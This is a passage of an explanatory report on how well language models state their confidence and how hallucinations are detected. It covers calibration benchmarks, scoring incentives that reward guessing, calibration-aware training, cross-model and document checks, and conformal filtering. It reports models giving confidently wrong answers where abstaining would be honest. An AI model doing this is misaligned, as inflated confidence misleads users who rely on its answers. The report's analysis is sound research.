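| Model | Calibration error | Share of answers with confidence of at least 90% | Accuracy of those answers |
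| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.307 | 85% | 63% |

Claude models rarely reported high confidence, and when they did, it mostly matched their accuracy. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had lower calibration errors than Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. The comparison with OpenAI and Google models isn't entirely fair, because those models ran at low reasoning effort. GPT-5 did worse at low effort in *ConfidenceBench*, with a Brier score of 0.141, against 0.117 at the standard setting. The labels are also subjective, so trained annotators would disagree about some of the answers marked wrong.

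A test on financial documents found a similar difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked each model 41 questions three times, giving it only the documents it needed. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 83% right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and got 95% of them right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable's accuracy on answers with at least 90% confidence fell to 89%, while its average confidence fell by one point. The test is small. Its automatic grader also sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as a date written differently, so the results probably exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat.

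The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Removing entries that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's stated chances averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

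Solving nine open problems is impressive. The forecasts probably looked worse than they would have on problems chosen by someone else, because a model that picks problems by its own estimate of success will tend to pick those it overestimates. The model also gave its numbers before it tried the problems, whereas the other tests measured confidence in a finished answer. Even so, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide where to spend computing time, as long as they ignored the percentages.

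Some current models are close to calibrated on some tasks, while others state 98% confidence almost every time, so these measurements don't support a general claim that language models are overconfident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since most of these tests, so the most useful figures for a user are those for the exact model and a similar kind of question.

### Why a model might guess instead of declining

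The extreme case of low stated confidence is "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so the model can't infer a birthday that the training text rarely mentions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

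Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing. A model whose best guess has a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then beats declining only if

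$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For a target of 75%, the penalty is three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.)

| Chance that the best guess is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a three-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Model declines | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, which marks answers as right, wrong or not attempted. The last row of the next table shows the models' scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a target of 50%.

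| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, it scores far lower. But gpt-5-thinking-mini also does poorly. It was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, and a model that declined every question would have beaten it with a score of zero.

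The argument is convincing about incentives, but it doesn't show how much developers at any particular company let these benchmarks shape training. It also explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures, because a model marked only right or wrong loses nothing by guessing and adding that it is only 30% sure.

One prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, does penalise errors. It scores models from −100 to 100, with no penalty for refusing to answer, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and that the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on a revised version that leaves out the easiest questions, according to Artificial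 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Much of that progress comes from models answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong, so it still gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Some much weaker models are better at abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the same benchmark, which fits OpenAI's Māori example.

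### Training for calibrated confidence

The reward used to train reasoning models often has the same flaw as the benchmarks: one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed it. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

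$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model outputs a confidence of 100%, the Brier penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected reward is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If the model outputs 60% instead, the expected penalty is 0.24 and the expected reward rises to 0.36. In general, outputting the true probability $p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

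Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

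| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as would be expected if it stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, calibration error fell by more than half to 0.21, which is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

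Prompting achieved much less than training. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Users cannot change the reward used in training, so prompting is the only one of the two methods available to them.

A model can also learn to decline a problem before trying to solve it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They had each model attempt every problem five times to see which ones it could solve, then rewarded it for choosing accordingly. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.80 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both choices, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy with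 five sampled answers. The trained model used about 151 tokens per decision and didn't have to produce a solution first.

Yang and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning kept essentially all of their ability to solve the mathematics problems, while models trained to imitate the correct choice as a bare label kept only about a third of it on average.

### Is the number just a manner of speaking?

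Critics object that a stated confidence is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right. People who write "I'm 95% sure" rarely report how often they turn out to be wrong.

Some evidence fits this well. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers above 90% look similar. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt told models that 25 meant a random guess. On questions designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, strong models picked the right option far more than 25% of the time but still tended to state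 25%, a number they seem to have taken from the prompt.

The best reply is that stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones, which a mere manner of speaking would not do. Besides the conjectures, *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence over 23,391 answers to mathematics problems by gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model's confidence was far too high, averaging 79% when 52% of the answers were right, but it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

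That reply doesn't fully establish that the model has special knowledge of itself. The model may give lower confidence scores because a question looks hard, which another model could judge just as well. To test for self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare a model's ratings of its own answers with a similarly capable model's ratings of the same answers.

Studies of models' internals offer mixed support for asking a model how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2026 study that found that a model computes a confidence while generating its answer, and that this explains part of the stated number beyond what token probabilities explain. It also describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence lie in unrelated directions, and another study that located circuits that raise stated confidence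 on wrong answers. Perhaps models hold better information about their errors than their stated numbers convey. That would help explain why RLCR can improve the numbers so much without adding to the model's knowledge.

If so, a developer can correct some of the distortion. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* applies isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy of graded answers around that level and never reverses the order. After correction, only 14% of gpt-oss's answers had a confidence of 70% or more, and 91% of those were right. The method requires graded answers from the same model on the same kind of question. A developer can collect these, but someone using a chat app usually can't.

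## The case for checking answers against something outside the model

Before a developer can correct a model's stated confidence, somebody has to look up the facts and grade its answers. Researchers who favour outside checks argue that every detector needs such a step somewhere. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether Illingworth's paper appeared in 2018 or 2019, and the training text says 2019 in both. A model trained on that text would give the same answers in both worlds, with the same variation and the same stated confidence. Any score computed from its output alone would also be the same, even though 2019 is correct in only one of them.

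Disagreement and stated confidence still help in practice, except when a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly. But some evidence suggests that detectors already use nearly all the information that repeated answers contain about errors. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from three open-weight models and recorded how strongly each answer entailed each of the others. They trained a neural network on these records, together with the correct labels, to approximate the best possible error predictor using that data. In every test, the best existing method came close to the network's AUROC. A different network might do better, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, but a better formula for measuring disagreement probably wouldn't improve detection much.

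### An impossibility theorem

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could learn from true statements alone. They treat detection as a game against an adversary:

1. The adversary picks the true world $K$ from a list of candidates $L_1, L_2, \dots$, where each candidate is the set of statements that would be true in that world.
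2. The adversary also picks $G$, the set of statements that the model outputs. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.
3. At each step, the detector sees one more true statement. It may also ask, for finitely many statements, whether the model outputs them.
4. The detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, and the game moves to the next step.

The adversary can show the true statements in any order and repeat them, but must show each one eventually. The detector succeeds if, whatever the adversary picked, all its guesses are correct from some step onwards.

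Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the true world from the same statements. Learning theorists call this task language identification. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that it is possible only for a limited range of lists.

In the easy half of the proof, a learner that has identified the true world searches all possible statements for one that the model outputs but that is false in that world. The other half assumes that a working detector exists. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has already seen. Only candidates that contain the whole true world, possibly with false statements added, are never discarded this way. The learner therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate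 with false additions, so the first candidate on the list that still passes both tests is the true world.

In a small example where detection fails, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $n$ only the first $n$ statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model outputs every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except that last one. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because world 1 may be the true one. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on without end. Every statement is eventually shown, so everything the model outputs is true, and the detector is wrong infinitely often.

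(The paper illustrates the game with a different list, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. It states that no detector can succeed there, which is a mistake. The smallest number in each world identifies it, so a learner who always guesses the smallest number seen so far will eventually be right. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds when the detector also sees labelled errors. In a second version of the game, the adversary has to show every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector waits for a statement that is labelled false and that the model outputs. Such a statement will eventually appear if the model hallucinates, and only then.

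Real detectors score single answers, whereas the detector in the game judges a whole model, and current models are already known to make some errors. Real detectors can also be useful without being perfect. The detector in the game gets information only about whether a model outputs a statement, while semantic entropy depends on how often it does. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as clean data and unlimited computing power, make the game easier than reality, so a negative result should carry over. That is a fair argument about those simplifications, but requiring the detector to eventually become perfect against an adversary makes the game harder.

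The positive result is also limited, because the detector only catches falsehoods that somebody has already labelled. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a practical detector would need. The theorem does support the conclusion that a detector can't learn which plausible statements are false from more true text alone.

### Comparing answers with a second model

The simplest source of outside information is another model. Xue and colleagues compare answers with a score that they call mean pairwise distance. If the target model gives answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the second model gives $b_1, \dots, b_m$, and $E$ is the degree to which one answer entails another, from 0 to 1, the distances within the target and between the two models are

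$$d_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} E(a_j, a_k), \qquad d_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} E(a_j, b_k).$$

Running a second model on every question is expensive. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the second model has 70 billion, the check adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues therefore call the second model only in doubtful cases:

1. The detector samples ten answers from the target and computes $d_{\text{self}}$.
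2. If $d_{\text{self}}$ is below a low threshold, the detector accepts the answer. If it is above a high threshold, the detector flags it.
3. If $d_{\text{self}}$ falls in between, the detector samples ten answers from the second model, computes $d_{\text{cross}}$, and flags the answer if this exceeds a third threshold.

They tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of short factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC over self-comparison was between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the question set. Even a weaker second model helped, although calling it too often made the results worse again. The two-stage design modestly reduced the number of calls to the second model. The detector had to call it on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain, and on 40% to 49% to keep 70%.

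The table shows the method's results for two sets of invented answers about the date of Illingworth's paper. Two answers score 1 if their years match and 0 if they differ.

| Target's ten answers | Second model's ten answers | $d_{\text{self}}$ | $d_{\text{cross}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 six times, 2019 three times, 2020 once | 2018 nine times, 2019 once | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2019 ten times | 2018 nine times, 2019 once | 0 | 0.90 |

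In the bottom row, the target model gives the same wrong date every time. Comparing its answers with the second model's would reveal the error, but $d_{\text{self}}$ is 0, so the two-stage detector accepts the date without making that comparison.

A group led from MIT found that checks against other models should not be skipped to save money when a model's own answers agree. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) define a model's epistemic uncertainty as how much more it disagrees with other models than with itself. This is in effect $d_{\text{cross}} - d_{\text{self}}$, averaged over several other models and with a general similarity score in place of entailment. Across ten pooled tasks, this gap separated wrong answers from right ones best when the model's own answers varied least. It was clearly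 larger for wrong answers even among the 5% of cases with the least variation, which Xue's rule would normally accept unchecked.

Their final score adds the epistemic part to the model's own variation, so it equals the average $d_{\text{cross}}$. It needs no more samples than self-comparison, because they drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different companies. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that the group had tried more complex ways of choosing the models, but "this very simple approach ended up working best".

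The combined score had a higher average AUROC than self-comparison on all ten tasks, with the three largest gains between 0.13 and 0.15. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the 0.59 baseline looks weak. The CVS Health group reached about 0.84 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA with text-only scorers and no second model.

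The method works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase similarly. It suits summarization less well, because two good summaries of the same article can include different details, and the score then counts a legitimate difference as a sign of error.

### Asking another model to judge

A second model can also judge the answer directly. Developers often use a general-purpose model for this, but in 2026 several companies began selling decision models. Like Jev in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, these models return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts and write no text.

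*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, in October. The five were Jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's clef, Perplexity's pplx-decider and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each judge received a response, the original instruction if there was one, and a definition of one type of hallucination. If that type was a conflict with a source, the judge also received the source. It returned a probability that the response contained that type of hallucination, and a probability above 50% counted as a flag.

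The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad responses that a judge flags and the share of good responses that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Type of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with a supplied source or goes beyond it | 82.7% | 82.7% |
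| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Ignores an instruction | 71.1% | 78.9% |

Perplexity's model was the best decision model on every type except fabrication, where GPT-6 Luna led. It was also the cheapest, at about $0.21 to judge all 9,852 items, compared with $30.80 for GPT-6 Sol.

Two models with equal scores can make very different errors. In a test of detecting conflicts with a source, Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 35% of the responses in that test were bad. If the error rates were the same in a service where 4% are bad, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 38 of the 40 bad responses in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 276 good ones. Perplexity's model would catch about 27 and wrongly flag about 31.

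Liu and colleagues found that all five models were overconfident on average, although the companies present their models' probabilities as a measure of certainty. Four were mildly overconfident, with average confidence 4 to 12 percentage points above accuracy, while GPT-6 Luna's gap was 18 points. Luna gave 65% of its verdicts at least 90% confidence, and 77% of those verdicts were right. GPT-6 Sol, which wrote out its own probability estimates, had a gap of 16 points and made 69% of its errors at 90% confidence or more.

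A developer can't fix this with one correction per model, because the gap depended much more on the dataset than on the judge. The probabilities were still somewhat useful for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.73 for the Perplexity and Cloudflare models.

That was enough to make checking with a second model worthwhile. Liu and colleagues used the most accurate decision model's answers for most items and sent the items it was least confident about, typically 20% to 30%, to another decision model. On the first three types of error in the table, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points and at least matched GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. They chose the settings on the same items they used for testing, but choosing them on separate items lowered accuracy by at most about half a point. A second decision model brought no improvement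 on self-contradictions.

A judge model with no source to consult can only compare a claim with what it learned in training. Although it is separate from the model that wrote the answer, both may have learned from much the same text.

### Errors that models share

Checking one model's answer with another model helps little if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often,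 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, the most accurate models available as checkers will also be the most likely to repeat a frontier model's mistakes.

The 60% agreement rate applies only to questions that both models get wrong. If a second model also fails on half of the questions that the target gets wrong, it would repeat about 30% of the target's errors. Its answers would differ on the rest, so the check would still expose most of the errors. The check would catch fewer errors involving widespread misconceptions, where both models probably learned the same falsehood.

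Shared errors also bias models that judge other models' answers. Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer who uses an old, cheap model to check a new one should expect it to flag some correct answers as errors.

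Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5%, five times as many.

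Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from choosing models from different developers. They applied simple classifiers to the activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. When they used the models' text outputs instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

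More models don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

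With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. On one dataset of 1,000 items, all nine judges agreed 319 times and were right in 90.9% of those cases. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. People often disagree on this task, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" are readings that many people share.

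The evidence on frontier models is thinner. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be a coincidence. Ding also notes that a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make several models look wrong together.

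Nearly all these tests used a short list of possible answers, which leaves few ways to be wrong. When models get open questions wrong, their answers can differ more, which may be why Hamidieh and colleagues found comparisons between models so useful there.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. A developer can ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. In tests on text outputs, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The method can't detect an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

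### Testing claims against documents

A document can settle a question that two models both get wrong, provided that it covers the point. A typical check of Illingworth's summary would go like this:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims that can stand alone, such as "the paper appeared in 2019" and "the paper found that poetry boosts memory by 27%".
2. A search tool looks for passages that bear on each claim. Here, the best source is the paper itself.
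3. An entailment model or a judge compares each claim with the passages and marks it as supported, contradicted or not covered.
4. The detector flags contradicted claims and, if the developer wants a strict check, those that the passages don't cover.

This check would catch both errors even if the model repeated them every time. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) applies the same idea to long texts, measuring the share of individual facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

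Each step can fail. The splitting may drop a qualification, and the search may return the wrong paper. Liu and colleagues tested only the comparison step because their dataset, RAGTruth, supplies the source with each response. In one example, a news article reports that three alleged attackers were killed, but the summary gives the number as four. The judges had to assess whole responses, and isolated errors were easy to miss. Perplexity's model flagged 96% of responses with at least three unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of the responses with one unsupported passage, but it also raised many false alarms.

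A claim may be true even if no retrieved document mentions it. For this test, Liu and colleagues told the judges to flag unsupported information "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". That rule is sensible for a tool that summarises contracts, but for a general chatbot it would flag correct answers about obscure subjects, where documents are hardest to find and users most need help.

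A document's support doesn't make a claim true, either. If a detector checks the support chatbot's answers against the same outdated price list the chatbot uses, it will approve every old price. Even carefully prepared references go out of date. Liu and colleagues give the claim that 19 European Union member states use the euro as an example of a factual error, and they give the correct number as 20. That was right from 2023 until the end of 2025, but Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. A detector that relied on a document from 2024 would now approve 20 and flag the correct answer, 21.

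## The case for statistical guarantees

Repeated answers, stated confidence and outside checks all produce a score, but the developer still has to choose a threshold. Suppose a detector scores answers from 0 to 1 and an app hides every answer above 0.5. The developer can't tell from that threshold whether 2% or 30% of the remaining answers are false. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, criticize uncertainty scores in general on these grounds, since a threshold chosen by intuition doesn't guarantee anything about the answers users see.

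Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a score threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on average for new cases of the same kind. Its main appeal is that it assumes little: the model can be a black box, the score can be crude, and the developer doesn't need a theory of why the model makes mistakes.

The labelled examples also include errors that the score can't detect. If 4% of a model's answers contain self-consistent errors, about 4% of the labelled examples will contain them too. A developer aiming for an error rate of 10% can then make the threshold strict enough to keep all other errors below 6%.

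### Setting the threshold

Suppose a filter scores every claim in an answer by how well supported it seems, then deletes those that score below a threshold. For each labelled answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would delete all its false claims. This required threshold is high if a false claim scores well, and as low as possible if the answer contains no false claims.

With nine labelled answers, the developer could set the filter to the highest threshold that any of them requires. A false claim can then survive in a tenth answer only if that answer requires a higher threshold than the other nine. If all ten answers come from the same source in no particular order, each is equally likely to require the highest threshold, so the chance that the tenth does is one in ten.

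The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the ten cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, whatever the source. The assumption can fail if, for example, users ask about subjects that differ from those in the labelled examples.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general version, called split conformal prediction. A developer with $n$ labelled cases and a target error rate of $\alpha$ sorts the required thresholds from lowest to highest, $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and sets the filter to

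$$\hat{q} = r_k, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The required threshold of a new case is equally likely to fall into any of $n+1$ positions: below $r_1$, between two neighbouring values, or above $r_n$. In $k$ of these positions it is no higher than $r_k$, so

$$P(r_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 100 labelled prompts and a target of 10%, $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, which rounds up to 91. The threshold is therefore the 91st smallest of these required thresholds, which the literature calls calibration scores. The probability that it is high enough for a new answer is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest would give a probability of 89.1%, just short of the required 90%.

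This calculation assumes that no two required thresholds are equal, but ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, the probability exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, so the filter isn't much stricter than it needs to be. Stricter targets require more labelled examples. To limit errors to 1%, the developer needs at least 99, because with fewer, even the highest required threshold can't guarantee that rate and the filter must delete everything.

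The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the scores. If they were random noise, the filter would delete true and false claims alike, and it would have to delete a great many to meet the target. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the quality of the score mostly determines whether the results are useful.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers. An image classifier, for example, might return several species of animal, with a 90% chance that the right one is among them. Producing a set doesn't work well for open questions, where the list of possible answers could be endless.

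*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) solves this problem by making answers less specific. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Kentucky" is also a correct answer, and because it stands for a set of more detailed answers, it would still be correct if he had been born elsewhere in the state. Deleting a claim from a longer text works the same way, because the shorter text is compatible with more possible facts.

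Their method first sets a threshold:

1. GPT-4 answers each labelled prompt, then splits its answer into small claims.
2. GPT-4 writes five more answers at a temperature of 1. A claim's score is the number of these answers that contain it, and GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
3. A person checks every claim in the original answers.
4. The developer works out each answer's required threshold and picks one by the formula above.

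For a new prompt, the system splits and scores the answer the same way, deletes the claims below the threshold, and has GPT-4 merge the rest into prose. This procedure guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the remaining claims are supported.

The table applies this to a short summary of Illingworth's paper, with invented scores.

| Claim | New summaries that contain it | Supported by the paper |
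| --- | --- | --- |
| Illingworth and Jack wrote the paper | 5 | yes |
| It is about using poetry to discuss environmental change | 5 | yes |
| It uses poems from workshops in Manchester and Bristol | 3 | yes |
| It appeared in 2019 | 2 | no |
| It found that poetry boosts memory by 27% | 0 | no |

If this summary were one of the 100 labelled answers, its required threshold would be 3, the lowest whole number that removes both false claims. If it were instead a new answer, and the 91st smallest required threshold were 4, the filter would delete the last three claims and leave "Illingworth and Jack wrote a paper about using poetry to discuss environmental change". That sentence is true, but the filter would also have deleted the true claim about the workshops.

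If 2019 had been a self-consistent error, it would have stayed in the summary, and the summary would have been one of the failures that a 10% target allows.

Mohri and Hashimoto show a similar result for a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, with a target error rate of 20%. The filter removed claims about his date and place of birth and about three nominations for a literary award. It kept claims about his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books on Canadian politics and his teaching.

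They tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three collections: people from FActScore, real Google searches from Natural Questions, and competition mathematics problems from MATH. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. An answer counted as factual only if it contained no unsupported claim, so a biography with one wrong date did not count.

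| Prompts | Factual answers before filtering | Factual answers after filtering | Share of claims deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google searches | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

They tested the filter by splitting each collection in half at random 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and checking the results on the other. On average, the results were very close to the targets. The theorem already implies this, so it mostly confirms that they implemented the method correctly. The share of deleted claims is more informative because no theorem limits it. Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter wasn't meeting its target just by erasing the hardest answers.

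Results varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 prompts. The model was the early 2024 version of GPT-4, and a newer model would probably need fewer deletions on the same prompts.

### Reasoning in which one step depends on another

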